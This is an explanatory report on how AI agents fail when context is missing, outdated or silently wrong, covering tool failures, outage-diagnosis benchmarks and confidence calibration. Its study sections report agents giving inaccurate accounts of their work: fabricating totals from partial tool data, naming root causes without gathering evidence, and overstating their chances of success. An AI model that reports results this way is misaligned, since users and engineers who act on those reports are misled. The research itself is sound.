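Models can answer correctly without sufficient context for several reasons. Some questions have only two possible answers, so a guess has a fair chance. Sometimes the context supplies part of the answer and the model learned the rest in training. The rater also makes mistakes. Joren and colleagues think that knowledge from training explains most of these correct answers. However, models still gave some correct answers after the researchers removed the questions that a model could answer without any documents.

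The number of correct answers lost by abstaining when context is insufficient depends heavily on the questions. On the 52 hand-labeled pairs with insufficient context, GPT-4o was right 23.1% of the time and the other models no more than 10%. The researchers had made those pairs difficult on purpose. Abstaining on them would have lost few correct answers and prevented wrong answers to 15% to 40% of the questions, depending on the model.

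The login agent lacks information about the service in every hour, but in normal hours it is usually right. If it always abstained, it would prevent 2,099 wrong answers over the 100 hours (99 in normal hours and 2,000 in the outage) but also withhold 1,881 right ones. In a normal hour, it would withhold 19 right answers to prevent one wrong one.

Joren and colleagues propose *selective generation*, which combines the rater's verdict with the model's own estimate that its answer is correct. For Gemma, they sampled 20 answers to each question and asked the model repeatedly whether an answer was correct. For the commercial models, where so many queries would be expensive, they asked for the two likeliest answers with a probability for each. They fed both signals into a logistic regression, which has the general form

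f = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a + b × confidence + c × sufficiency))),

where sufficiency is 1 or 0 and the numbers a, b and c come from fitting the formula to examples. The system gives the model's answer only if f is above a threshold. Raising the threshold means fewer answers, but a larger share of them should be right.

The combination improved accuracy on HotpotQA over confidence alone, by more than 10% for Gemma at the strictest settings and by more than 5% for Gemini when it answered about 70% of the questions. It added nothing for Gemma on Musique, where the fitted value of c was zero. The method would also do little about the 8:50 status result, because the context counts as sufficient and gives no obvious reason for doubt.

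### Newer models and one added sentence

Mohammadi (2026), in *When the Knowledge Runs Out*, tested Claude Haiku 4.5 and the small open model Llama 3.1 8B on three-part questions, often with reference material that covered only some of the parts. In one case, according to the material, a visa applicant pays a health surcharge and family members have the same entitlement as the applicant. The material contained nothing about what the applicant gets for the payment, though it would be easy to conclude that healthcare is free for the whole family.

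With no instruction about gaps, Claude Haiku 4.5 made unsupported claims about 71% of the parts that the material did not cover, and Llama about 90%. Mohammadi then added one sentence telling the models to answer only from the material and to point out any part it did not cover, and the rates fell to 0% and 6%. This suggests that much of the gap-filling comes from how developers phrase the task. However, this was a pilot with 30 cases by one researcher, and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored its own answers as well as Llama's. When Mohammadi switched to a stronger judge, the rates with the added sentence were 2% and 9%.

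The errors that remained were smaller and harder to spot. The models turned "many job sites prohibit bots" into "No", and "most programmes require 6.5" into "the score needed is 6.5". Similarly, a support agent could read that *most* login failures are caused by a forgotten password and tell a user that this is the cause of theirs.

Models trained to reason at length may recognise that a question lacks necessary information and still give a definite answer, according to *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026). Mohammadi cites a 2026 study by Yohanes Setiawan, also on small models, in which an instruction to abstain worked well when evidence was missing but not when it was misleading. An outdated document counts as misleading evidence because it leaves no visible gap.

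### Amazon's outdated wiki

In March 2026, an outdated document contributed to an incident on Amazon's shopping site. The press and the company disagree about how much AI had to do with that week's problems.

*Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026), a Fortune article, relays reporting by the Financial Times and CNBC on four high-severity incidents that hit Amazon's site in one week. One was a six-hour failure that locked shoppers out of checkout, account information and prices. An internal document for a meeting about the incidents originally named "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern that went back to the third quarter of 2025. The Financial Times, which saw both versions, reported that this reference was deleted before the meeting. According to CNBC, Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president responsible, acknowledged in a note that safeguards for generative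 AI were not fully established and announced "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical systems.

Amazon replied that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and that none involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had "inferred from an outdated internal wiki". Amazon attributes the incident to its own systems, which let a user's error spread further than it should have. It also denies introducing new approval requirements for engineers who work with AI tools, and says its cloud business, AWS, was not involved.

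The press account is evidence that people inside Amazon at one point suspected a wider connection with AI, but a line deleted from a draft does not show that they were right. Amazon's statement is the only first-hand account of the wiki incident. The company had little reason to invent the detail about the wiki, but it has an obvious interest in claiming that there was only one such case. Neither account identifies which incident it was, so they don't establish that the wiki played a part in the six-hour failure. The mention of "controlled friction" and the denial of new approval requirements could both be accurate, since there are other ways to slow down a change.

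Even in Amazon's narrow version, an outdated page led to definite advice, and an engineer followed it. The word "inferred" suggests that the page may not have contained the advice itself. The page evidently supported an answer, so a check for sufficient context might well have passed it. Amazon does not say what the page covered or whether the tool showed the engineer the page's date.

### Tools that fail without an error

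An agent can avoid old documents by querying a live system, but it then has to interpret the result. Ye and Dang (2026), in *SilentProbe*, sent four nearly identical requests to a commercial data service, filtering by job seniority and company size. The service returned 28,417 results when they wrote the seniority as "vp" and none when they wrote it as "vice_president". When they wrote the size range with a hyphen instead of the comma the service expected, it returned 160,884 results, the same number as with no size filter. All four responses carried HTTP status 200, the web's code for success, and no error message. An agent that receives zero results this way can't tell whether no records match or it used the wrong word.

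The login agent could run into the same problem. Suppose it has a tool that lists open incidents and asks for those that affect "login", while the monitoring system files them under "auth-gateway". The tool returns an empty list, and the agent concludes that the service is fine. How much an empty list should count depends on how often the tool would return one during an outage. Let p be the chance of an outage before the check, and m the chance that the list comes back empty even though there is one. If the list is always empty in normal hours, then

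P(outage | empty list) = (p × m) / (p × m + 1 − p).

About half of the login messages arrive during the outage, so p is roughly 0.5. If the tool misses one outage in five, an empty list lowers the chance of an outage to about 17%. If the tool uses the wrong name and misses every outage, the chance stays at 50%, even though the tool returns the same empty list.

Some tools report a failure in a response marked as successful. According to *Agent Lifecycle Toolkit (ALTK)* (2026), when a reply such as "Service under maintenance" or "No results found" arrives with status 200, agents often accept it as a correct final answer.

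Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, measured how often faulty tools lead to false answers. They gave four agents 30 tasks with real files, databases and a local web server, and made a tool fail in one of nine ways. Of 2,100 runs, 17.3% ended with the agent asserting something wrong or unsupported. When a tool returned only part of the data, the share rose to 38.3%. In one run, the agent received half of the rows and reported their sum, $32,000, as the total revenue, when the true total was $48,750. But when the operating system refused access to a file, 78.1% of runs ended with an honest report of failure or no answer.

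A second experiment kept the point of failure fixed and changed only what the tool returned. On these tasks, partial data led to false answers most often, in 35.2% of runs, compared with about 20% for a valid but empty result and 16.0% for an explicit message that the data was unavailable. For the login agent, a partial result might be a list of incidents that includes a minor billing fault but omits the login failure.

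Kaynar and colleagues also tried instructing the agent to report unavailable data and never make up a value. This reduced false answers after refused access from 15% to 6%, but after partial data the rate went from 38% to 40%. Mohammadi's added sentence worked much better, probably because his models could compare each part of the question with the material and identify what was missing. Partial data is harder to detect because half a table looks like a complete one. Kaynar and colleagues then built a checking system in which a second model and some code compared the agent's answer with the tool results. It cut false answers from 17.3% to 10.8% overall, but only from 38.3% to 32.1% after partial data, because a sum over half the rows is consistent with a tool result that contains only those rows.

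*Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) reports a similar result from 1,920 trials with six other model configurations. Agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of trials when the tool returned an explicit error, but in 58.8% when it returned a plausible wrong value, such as a number that was off by 20% to 60%. They also did so in 26.8% of trials where the tool had worked, so part of the 58.8% may be general suspicion. Telling agents to check every result made no measurable difference, though Kraishan tested this on only one pair of models.

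The two experiments gave conflicting evidence on whether more reasoning helps. When Kaynar and colleagues stopped their agents from reasoning in writing before each action, false answers rose from 17.3% to 25.6%. Kraishan compared reasoning models with ordinary models from the same families and found that the reasoning models detected problems less often, by 9.3 percentage points. Some written reasoning may help while longer private deliberation adds nothing, but the experiments' tasks and measures differ too much to tell.

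Such a failure is also hard to attribute to one component. *Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* (2026), an audit of a collection of scientific tools, argues for testing the whole chain of agent, connecting software and tool. In the login example, the monitoring system returned the data requested, the connecting software passed it on, and the agent drew a reasonable conclusion from it. Engineers who tested each part separately might find nothing wrong.

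### A service that changes after the check

A correct and complete check can also lead to a wrong answer if the service changes before the agent acts. Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem. Neither Kaynar and colleagues nor Kraishan tested it, so what follows is reasoning rather than an experimental finding. Kraishan's wrong values are the closest case, but they may be easier to notice than an expired value. A corrupted number can contradict something else in the conversation, whereas "all systems operational" was true when the tool returned it.

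Suppose the company saves effort by sharing one status result across all its conversations for 30 minutes. The result from 8:50 then remains in use until 9:20. The outage begins at 9:00, so by 9:20 about 667 customers have received advice based on the outdated result. With a new check every 10 minutes, an outage that starts at a random moment goes unnoticed for five minutes on average, or about 167 messages. The same delay at the end of the outage does much less damage because, if complaints drop straight back to 20 an hour, only one or two customers hear that the service is still down after it has recovered.

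Checking separately for each message shortens the delay but does not remove it. The agents in Kaynar and colleagues' experiment took an average of 11 steps per run, and a support agent might check the service at the first step and send a reset link at the last. On some services a reset also ends the customer's open sessions, so a reset that was harmless at the time of the check could lock out someone who was still logged in on their phone.

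For actions, the company could have the login system block resets while it is failing, so that the check and the action happen together. Advice is harder to protect this way, because a reply that was correct when the agent sent it at 8:59 may be out of date when the customer reads it at 9:10.

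## How agents misdiagnose a live outage

A status check can show that login is failing but not why, and some companies now use an agent to find the cause as well. Suppose the company in the example gives a second agent the telemetry that the support agent lacks and asks it for the root cause. Its answer affects what the engineers repair first. It may also end up in the notice that the support agent reads, so an error in the diagnosis could enter the support agent's context as fact.

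### From an alert to a named cause

Large online services usually consist of many small programs, called *microservices*, that call one another over a network. Suppose each login passes through a gateway ("auth-gateway") to a session service, which stores a record of the new session in the accounts database. At 9:00 a maintenance job switches the database to read-only by mistake. It now refuses every new record, so nobody can log in. (A password reset fails too, because it also has to write to the database.)

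The gateway retries each failed login three times and logs an error for all four attempts, so 5,000 failed logins produce 20,000 errors. The session service logs the refusals only as warnings, which the error count excludes. The database logs its mode change in a single line.

A sound investigation might go like this:

1. The monitoring system sends an alert that failed logins have passed a set limit.
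2. The agent queries the metrics for errors by service. The gateway is far ahead of everything else.
3. It opens the trace of one failed login and follows the request from the gateway to the session service to the database, where the write fails.
4. It reads the session service's logs and finds warnings about a read-only database.
5. It forms the hypothesis that the read-only setting is the cause. If so, the failures should have begun when the setting changed, and people who were already logged in should still be able to view their accounts. It checks both.
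6. It names the database setting as the root cause.

An agent that stops after the second step blames the gateway, and restarting it would achieve nothing. The engineer's 9:05 note, "Elevated errors on auth-gateway", accurately describes a symptom, but an agent could easily mistake it for a diagnosis.

*Cloud-OpsBench* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) includes a similar chain in TrainTicket, a test application with 41 microservices. The agent learns only that payments are failing. It has to look up which services the payment service depends on, pick out the order service, and find the rejected writes in that service's logs. The fault is in a read-only database that several services share. In cases like this, agents sometimes blamed the application services that had logged the database errors. In others, they blamed the component with the most conspicuous symptoms, such as a failing front page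 or a prominent processor alert.

In *Can Claude Fix Itself?*, a 2026 conference talk, Palcuie describes using Claude to investigate outages of Claude at Anthropic, where he works on reliability. The servers keep intermediate results in a cache so that they don't have to process the same text twice. When they lose the cache, they have to reprocess many prompts, and on his graphs the number of requests roughly doubles at the moment errors appear. Each time, Claude concludes that demand has grown and that Anthropic needs more servers. Palcuie has corrected it six or seven times. He could add this case to Claude's standing instructions, but he expects Claude would still confuse correlation with causation in other cases. He also thinks Claude's explanation would convince a new colleague.

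Claude did better in another of Palcuie's stories. Server errors were rising on New Year's Eve, and Claude traced them to a fault in the code that handles images. It then noticed that about 200 accounts were each sending exactly 22 images, found some 4,000 accounts created in the same way, and told him this was fraud. Palcuie writes that he would have filed the errors as an ordinary bug. He calls the model superhuman at gathering signals but doesn't trust it to work out what they mean. These are one engineer's anecdotes, but he works at Anthropic and has little reason to exaggerate Claude's failures.

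### How often agents find the cause

Artificial Analysis and IBM's *ITBench-AA* (2026) measures how well agents diagnose outages across 59 tasks, 19 of them unpublished so that developers cannot train models on them. Each task is a recorded incident in Kubernetes, a widely used system for running microservices across many machines. The agent searches the recorded alerts, metrics, logs and traces, then submits a list of the components it identifies as the cause. It gets up to 100 turns per attempt and three attempts per task.

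The scoring rule is strict. A list that omits any of the true causes scores zero. A list that includes them all scores

(number of true causes) / (number of components listed).

In the login outage the only true cause is the accounts database, so the scores would be:

| Components the agent submits | Score |
|---|---|
| Accounts database | 1 |
| Accounts database, session service, auth-gateway | 1/3 |
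| Session service, auth-gateway | 0 |

An agent that submitted these three lists in three attempts would average 44%, even though two of them included the database. A score of 47% therefore means the agent found all the causes in at least 47% of its attempts, and possibly in many more.

Claude Opus 4.7 had the leading score in May 2026, when GPT-5.5 scored 46% and no model reached 50%. Artificial Analysis' *ITBench-AA Benchmark* results page now lists GPT-5.6 Sol first with 56.2%, followed by Step 5 Preview with 55.6% and Gemini 3.8 Flash with 52.5%.

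Longer investigations did not produce better scores at launch. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview averaged 83 turns per task and scored 30%, while GPT-5.5 averaged 31 turns and scored 46%. According to Artificial Analysis and IBM, models that investigate too much tend to list extra components, each of which lowers the score. Some of these are symptoms that appeared at the same time as the fault, and others belong to the software that the testers used to break the system on purpose. Blaming that software is wrong under the rules, but it is hardly a reasoning error, since the software did cause the fault. A real outage would seldom involve it.

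The comparison also mixes the effects of a model's ability and how long it investigates. Wang and colleagues separated these effects by running one model, GLM-5.1, in five set-ups. A diagnosis counted as correct only if it named both the faulty component and the type of fault. On TrainTicket, a basic loop of reasoning and tool calls took about 10 steps and was right in 55% of cases. The same model inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, took about 17 steps and was right in 67%. In OpenCode, another coding agent, it took 22 steps and was right in 63%.

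A longer investigation can help, provided the extra steps collect new information. In the main experiment, on the smaller of the two test applications, the small model Qwen3-8B took almost 16 steps per case, but 45% of its tool calls exactly repeated earlier ones. It diagnosed 21% of cases correctly.

### Vague reports and healthy systems

ITBench-AA starts the agent with a set of alerts, but an engineer on call may have much less. In *ORCA-Bench*, Gong, Choi and colleagues tested how much the opening report matters. Its 1,079 tasks are based on an online shop with 19 microservices, which ran for six days and produced more than 50 gigabytes of telemetry. Some reports name the failing service, while others contain only a phrase such as "users are reporting site issues". The researchers also varied how long the fault went unnoticed and how many faults overlapped.

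The best of five frontier models identified every root cause in 25.3% of medium-difficulty incidents. On the hardest tasks, where the agent had only a vague report, the best result was 10%. The weakest model proposed an implausible cause in roughly 40% of its investigations. In many wrong answers, as in the login outage, the agent named the most visible symptom because the faulty component was several steps upstream.

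The agents could also read the application's source code. When Gong and colleagues withheld it, accuracy fell by 9 to 16 percentage points, depending on the model, and the agents generally invented causes more often. Telemetry can show that a service has become slow without showing which instruction is responsible. This matters for the login example because a company might well hesitate to give a support tool access to its code.

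Several of the researchers work for Traversal, a company that sells a tool for diagnosing outages, and the others are at Columbia University and Cornell Tech. Traversal benefits if general-purpose models score badly, and in its summary of the results it argues that companies need "purpose-built data infrastructure", which it sells. The results should therefore be replicated independently, which other researchers can attempt because the tasks are public. The scores may also have risen since, as they did on ITBench-AA.

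A useful feature of ORCA-Bench is its *control tasks*, in which nothing is broken and the correct answer is that there is no incident. Every task in ITBench-AA involves a real fault, so an agent that always blames something loses nothing by the habit. In use the habit could be expensive. Suppose the company ran its diagnostic agent once an hour over the 100 hours of the example. Even if the agent always recognised the outage, and named a nonexistent fault in only 10% of normal hours, it would report about 10 false incidents (99 × 0.1 = 9.9) along with the real one. The chance that any given report was real would be

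1 / (1 + 9.9) ≈ 9%.

The support agent makes the opposite mistake by assuming that nothing is wrong. An agent called in only during incidents has reason to assume that something is wrong. Either agent can settle on an answer based on its starting assumption, before it has looked at any evidence.

### Where the reasoning goes wrong

It is hard to tell from an agent's final score how it went wrong. *Stalled, Biased, and Confused* (Riddell, Riddell and colleagues, 2026) studies the reasoning of six open models in 48,000 simulated failure scenarios, using 300 recorded faults from two test systems. To isolate the reasoning, the researchers used ordinary software to turn the telemetry into alerts, limited each scenario to a single fault, and gave the model a map of which components depended on which. The model had to give three ranked hypotheses, each with a component, a type of fault and the path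 by which the fault had spread.

Even the best model, Qwen 3 with 32 billion parameters, included a fully correct hypothesis among its three in only 36% of cases on the smaller system and about 9% on the larger one. Random guessing would have achieved 6% and 0.4%, respectively.

Riddell and colleagues read 170 outputs closely and drew up a list of 16 reasoning failures. They then had GPT-5 label 3,073 further runs. Two of the researchers checked 30 of those labels and largely agreed with them. The list includes arithmetic mistakes, misread metrics and events in the wrong order. The seven failures in this table have the most to do with missing or neglected context:

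| Failure | What it would look like in the login outage |
|---|---|
| Anchoring bias | The agent settles on auth-gateway at once and never considers the database. |
| Arbitrary evidence selection | It reads the gateway's errors and skips the session service's warnings, for no good reason. |
| Failure to update belief | It finds that the gateway works normally and blames it anyway. |
| Repetition or stalled progress | It keeps planning the same query without getting any further. |
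| Fabricated evidence | It cites a memory alert that does not exist. |
| Confused provenance | It blames the gateway because the gateway reported the errors. |
| Evidential insufficiency | It blames the database on a weak clue and never checks the setting. |

Anchoring, arbitrary selection, failure to update and stalling were the clearest predictors of a wrong result. When one of them was present, the share of correct answers was at least 15 percentage points lower and at least 45% lower in relative terms. A drop from 33% to 18% would meet both thresholds. This is a correlation, and a difficult fault may cause both the stalling and the wrong answer. But anchoring could plausibly cause wrong answers by itself, since an agent that never considers the database never makes the one tool call that would supply the missing fact.

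Runs with confused provenance or insufficient evidence were *more* likely to contain a correct answer. Riddell and colleagues attribute this to their scoring method. Each run had to produce three hypotheses, and it counted as correct if any of them was right and as flawed if any of them was flawed. A model that identified the cause first and then added two weak guesses was therefore scored as both, so the result doesn't show that these flaws are harmless.

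Some models guessed because they did not check the system map. In the step-by-step set-up, the smaller Qwen model (4 billion parameters) used its tools to explore the map in only 23.4% of runs. Without the map, it had to make up the path the fault had taken, and it almost never gave a valid one.

More telemetry did not always help either. Withholding metrics typically lowered accuracy in locating the fault by 7 to 15 percentage points, and withholding logs made the type of fault harder to identify. But withholding alerts based on traces often improved the diagnosis. These alerts were numerous and noisy, and the models concentrated on which service had called which, overlooking other connections, such as two services running on the same machine. Removing traces altogether would be a poor remedy, because in the login outage the trace leads the agent to the database. Selecting a few relevant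 traces seems more promising, though the selector needs some idea of which ones are relevant.

All six were open models that a company could run on its own hardware. Most are far weaker than the current leaders, so the percentages are an outdated guide to what agents can do. Wang and colleagues describe anchoring and repeated queries in newer models too, so the failures are less dated than the percentages.

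### Right answers without the evidence

An agent can also name the correct cause without gathering the evidence to establish it. Detecting this requires knowing exactly which evidence was available in each case, so Wang and colleagues recorded the incidents. They broke a running system, confirmed that the fault had taken effect, and saved the responses of 12 diagnostic tools. The agent chooses its own queries and receives the saved responses. *Cloud-OpsBench* has 754 cases covering 57 types of fault, with an average of 599 saved responses per case for the smaller application and 1,708 for TrainTicket.

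The main benefit of testing agents on a snapshot is a fair comparison, because every agent faces the same outage. On a live system, the same deliberate fault can be mild in one run and severe in the next, depending on the traffic and on which requests are being retried, so two agents tested an hour apart may in effect face different outages. A snapshot also means nobody has to rebuild the system between runs.

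For each case, the researchers also listed the facts an agent would need to observe to justify the diagnosis, allowing for different ways to find them. GPT-5 named the right cause without collecting all the necessary evidence in 33.1% of cases on the smaller application and 29.4% on TrainTicket. In one case from the smaller application, most requests to a product catalogue had taken about 2 milliseconds or less, and the slowest tenth now took more than 4,000 milliseconds. The agent correctly reported an artificial delay in the service's code without opening the code, which contained an instruction to wait three seconds.

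Wang and colleagues examined 100 of these runs, from three models, by hand to check whether the criteria were too strict. In 73, the agent had stopped at a revealing error message without tracing its source. In 22, it had guessed from ambiguous evidence. In only 5 had the agent established the cause by a valid method that the criteria had omitted.

Like the password advice, the unsupported diagnoses assume a symptom has its usual cause, and they are right when it does. The test made such guesses easier by listing the permitted components and fault types. In a real outage, the agent has no such list. An engineer who sees only the named cause can't tell whether the agent checked it.

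A snapshot doesn't show how a system changes over time or responds to an action. The agent can't restart the session service and watch what happens, which is how people often test a hypothesis. It also can't see the outage spread or subside. The snapshot lacks evidence from well before the incident and anything that appears only later. If the agent requests data that nobody recorded, the software returns an error or an empty result, and the agent may take an empty result to mean that all is well.

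*SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on a live system. Its 90 problems include *metastable failures*, in which an overload sustains itself after its original trigger has gone. In one problem, the services wait only 50 milliseconds for a reply and retry up to 30 times. A brief strain on the processors makes requests time out, and the retries then keep the system overloaded. By the time an agent investigates, the strain may be over, and the remaining symptoms look like a lack of capacity. Because the system is live, the agent can change the retry setting and see whether the service recovers.

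SREGym also adds small disturbances unrelated to the fault, such as a program that crashes and restarts by itself. Across the agents and models that Clark and colleagues tested, correct diagnosis rates ranged from 38.1% to 72.6%, and successful repair rates from 40.4% to 78.5%. The agents handled application faults well but did much worse on some other kinds, such as operating system or hardware faults. When two faults occurred together, the agents tended to explain only part of the problem.

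### Whether the tests are too harsh or too lenient

The best scores on these benchmarks are 25.3% on ORCA-Bench at medium difficulty, 56.2% on ITBench-AA and 78% on the smaller application in Cloud-OpsBench. These scores vary too much to all measure the same ability, and the benchmarks differ in the models tested, the starting information and the scoring.

Strict scoring explains part of the low scores. ITBench-AA gives no credit for finding one of two causes, even though that would help an engineer. Clark and colleagues criticise older benchmarks for requiring an exact match with a label, since agents often scored nothing for correct diagnoses worded differently. They instead use a language model with a checklist of nine questions, and its verdicts agreed with a human expert's in 95 of 100 cases. Even with this more forgiving method, the best agent misdiagnosed more than a quarter of the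 problems.

Generic tooling probably also holds the scores down. Moving GLM-5.1 from a basic loop to Codex raised its accuracy by 5 percentage points on one application and 12 on the other. A company can also give its agent a memory. Anthropic's *Claude on call* describes an agent that responds first when the company's software-release process fails. It starts each investigation by reading a log of past incidents with their causes and fixes. One entry records an engineer's mistaken assumption based on a configuration file: "Config tells you what could go wrong; metrics tell you what did."

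Gong and colleagues list the lack of such background knowledge as one reason ORCA-Bench *overestimates* agents. That seems backwards, because an agent that starts without any history is at a disadvantage that a company could at least partly remove. Their stronger reasons are that real systems are larger, keep changing, and depend on unwritten knowledge.

Past cases also don't always help. Wang and colleagues gave three models examples of successful investigations with similar symptoms. Average accuracy rose from 70% to 79% on the smaller application but fell from 58% to 56% on TrainTicket. Similar symptoms can have different causes, so an old case may lead the agent to the wrong one. An incident log can also go out of date, like the wiki page behind the bad advice at Amazon.

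The tests are easier than real outages in other ways. The researchers introduce the faults themselves, which favours faults that somebody has thought of. Wang and colleagues discarded 46 of their 800 planned cases because the symptoms were not stable or clear enough to diagnose. A benchmark needs that kind of filter, but the symptoms of a real outage can be unstable or unclear. Most of the tests also let the agent work on one incident at a time, with no customers waiting and no colleague changing the system during the investigation. Palcuie similarly criticises benchmarks that package the problem into a clean prompt.

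Scores dropped a long way when researchers made the conditions harder. The best result on ORCA-Bench fell from 25.3% at medium difficulty to 10% on the hardest tasks, which had vague reports. On TrainTicket, GPT-5 diagnosed 88% of the easy faults, 89% of the medium ones and none of the hard ones, in which services slowed down without an explicit error. These drops are larger than the gains from better tooling. The headline scores are therefore probably too high for a new kind of outage, though they may well be too low for a fault that recurs at a company with good records.

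The support agent doesn't need to know the root cause. Knowing that login is failing for everyone is enough for it to stop recommending password resets. The diagnostic agent can report that correctly even if it wrongly blames the gateway. The wrong cause leads to trouble when somebody acts on it. Suppose the engineers restart the gateway at 9:30. The restart resets the error counter, so the count drops to zero for a minute, and the diagnostic agent reports that the incident is over. The support agent would then go back to recommending password resets while the database was still read-only.

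## Whether an agent can tell that it may be wrong, and say so

A support agent that recommends a password reset during a login outage would do less harm if it also said it was unsure, because the customer might then wait or check the status page. This works only if the agent's confidence drops when its answers get worse, and its confidence doesn't drop during the outage.

### Measuring the gap between confidence and accuracy

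To measure calibration, the match between confidence and accuracy, researchers sort an agent's N answers into bins by confidence (0 to 10%, 10 to 20% and so on) and compare the two in each bin. The *expected calibration error* is the average difference:

ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) × |acc(b) − conf(b)|,

where n_b is the number of answers in bin b, acc(b) is the share of them that are right, and conf(b) is their average confidence. An ECE of zero means perfect calibration.

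The login agent assigns a 94% chance to a user-side cause for every login message, so all its answers fall into one bin and the formula reduces to a single difference.

| Messages included | Confidence | Right | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,980 from normal hours | 94% | 95% | 0.01 |
| 2,000 from the outage | 94% | 0% | 0.94 |
| All 3,980 | 94% | 47% | 0.47 |

A company that tested only ordinary hours would find the agent almost perfectly calibrated. If it included the outage but averaged over hours, it would find an even smaller calibration error, because 94% is the hourly average.

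An agent can also have a low calibration error without being able to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. If it gave 47% confidence for every message, its error over all 3,980 would be about zero, though its confidence would be far too low in normal hours and far too high in the outage. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) therefore recommends reporting other measures too. One is the *AUROC*, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. It is 0.5 for any agent whose confidence never changes, including both versions of the login agent. Another is the *Brier score*, the average of (c − y)², where c is the confidence and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Over all the login messages, a constant 94% scores 0.47 and a constant 47% scores 0.25. An estimate of 95% in normal hours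 and 0% in the outage would score 0.02.

### What the usual signals measure

The simplest way to get a confidence estimate is to ask the model for a number along with its answer. This adds about one line of text and works with any commercial model. According to Lin and colleagues' review of 120 papers, these numbers tend to be high and round, and training on human ratings may push them higher. It is also unclear how well they reflect what goes on inside the model. A model writes its stated confidence much as it writes a justification for its answer, and earlier experiments found that a plausible justification can omit the feature that influenced the answer.

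*Token probabilities* come from the model's calculations rather than its own report. The model assigns a probability to each possible next token, so an answer of n tokens has the probability

P(answer) = P(token₁ | context) × … × P(tokenₙ | context, earlier tokens).

Long answers score lower simply because they have more tokens. At 95% per token, a 10-token answer gets 60% and a 20-token answer gets 36%, so developers often use the average per token instead. The probability is also split between different wordings of the same answer ("Paris", "It's Paris"), which can look like doubt. One way around this is to show the model its own answer and read the probability it assigns to the word "True". However, Matsnev (2026) points out in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* that most commercial services do not give customers these probabilities.

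A third method draws several answers to the same question and measures how far they agree. The simplest score is the share of the most common answer. *Semantic entropy* first groups the answers by meaning and then computes

H = −Σ_m p_m × log p_m,

where p_m is the share of answers with meaning m. If 20 out of 20 answers blame the password, H is zero. If one of them blames something else, H is about 0.2 (with natural logarithms).

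Agreement looks like strong evidence. If the 20 answers were independent judgments, each with a 6% chance of being wrong, it would be practically impossible for all of them to be wrong together. But they all assume that the service is working. Let a be the chance that all 20 blame the password. Because the context is the same in both states, a is also the same. About half of the login messages arrive during the outage, so

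P(outage | agreement) = 0.5a / (0.5a + 0.5a) = 0.5.

The agreement has told the company nothing about the outage.

Asking different models helps less than one might hope. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic predict whether coding tasks would succeed before work on them began. The three models agreed on 87% of the tasks, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right.

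Repeated sampling is also hard to use with agents. Taking 20 samples at each of 11 steps requires 220 model runs. A company also cannot safely repeat a run that takes real actions, because a second run of the login agent would send the customer a second reset link.

*Conformal prediction* returns a set of possible answers instead of a score. It guarantees that

P(the set contains the right answer) ≥ 1 − α,

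where the developer chooses α, the acceptable error rate. Suppose the company chooses 10% and treats every cause other than the user as one option, "the service". It could proceed as follows:

1. For each of the 1,980 messages from normal hours, it looks up the probability the agent gave to the true cause. This is 94% when the cause was on the user's side and 6% otherwise.
2. It sets the threshold as high as it can while at least 90% of these values still reach it, with a small correction for the number of cases. Here the threshold is 94%.
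3. For each new message, it returns every cause with a probability of at least 94%.

The resulting set always contains only one cause, a problem on the user's side. That is correct for 95% of messages in normal hours, as guaranteed, and for none during the outage. KnowNo, a robot planner that Lin and colleagues describe, acts when its set contains one option and requests help when it contains several. A support agent with the same rule would never request help with these messages.

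The guarantee fails because it requires new cases to be *exchangeable* with the calibration cases, meaning that shuffling them all together would make no statistical difference. Messages from the outage are not exchangeable with messages from normal hours. The company could restore the guarantee by calibrating on a random sample of all 3,980 messages. But the agent gave the true cause 94% in only 47% of those, so the threshold would drop to 6% and the set would be useless because it would contain both causes for every message.

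Researchers have extended conformal prediction to some kinds of change, including covariate shift. An outage is harder because the right answer changes while the message stays the same. Another problem is that each step an agent takes depends on the ones before it. Lin and colleagues conclude that standard conformal methods do not directly cover such sequences.

All of these methods use only the model and its context. If neither contains any sign of the outage, no calculation on them can reveal it, even one that reads the model's internal activations. The methods can still help with gaps that leave some trace, such as an unfamiliar subject or two documents that contradict each other.

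### How well agents predict their own success

An agent also has to judge whether a whole series of actions will work. Kaddour and colleagues tested this on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a collection of programming problems that require an average of 107 changed lines across about four files. GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 each attempted the tasks. A second agent, running on the same model, then estimated the chance of success at different points:

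- Before the work began, it received the task description and could read the code but not run it.
- During the work, it reviewed the steps so far when the first agent was 25%, 50% and 75% of the way through.
- Afterwards, it reviewed the finished change, again without running any tests.

In a variant of the last review, the instructions told the agent to look for bugs before giving its estimate. The table compares the average predictions with the actual success rates. (Some predictions are the success rate plus the overconfidence that the paper reports, so they may be off by a point.)

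| | Actual success | Predicted before | Predicted after | Predicted after looking for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 73% | 61% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 77% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 61% | 47% |

The estimates were also poor at separating good work from bad. Those from the ordinary review after the work had an AUROC between 0.51 and 0.58, barely better than chance. Estimates made before the work were slightly better for all three models (0.53 to 0.64), even though the agent had less information then. There were only 100 tasks, so these differences could be due to chance.

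One explanation is that a plausible solution makes an agent overlook a gap it had already noticed. In one task, an agent had to add a dark-mode setting to a web browser. Before starting, it estimated a 45% chance of success because it could not look up the exact name of a setting in Chromium, the software the browser is built on. After reviewing the finished code, which looked sensible, it raised the estimate to 82%, even though it still lacked the name. The code failed. Similarly, a well-written help article could make a support-desk agent forget that it has not checked the service.

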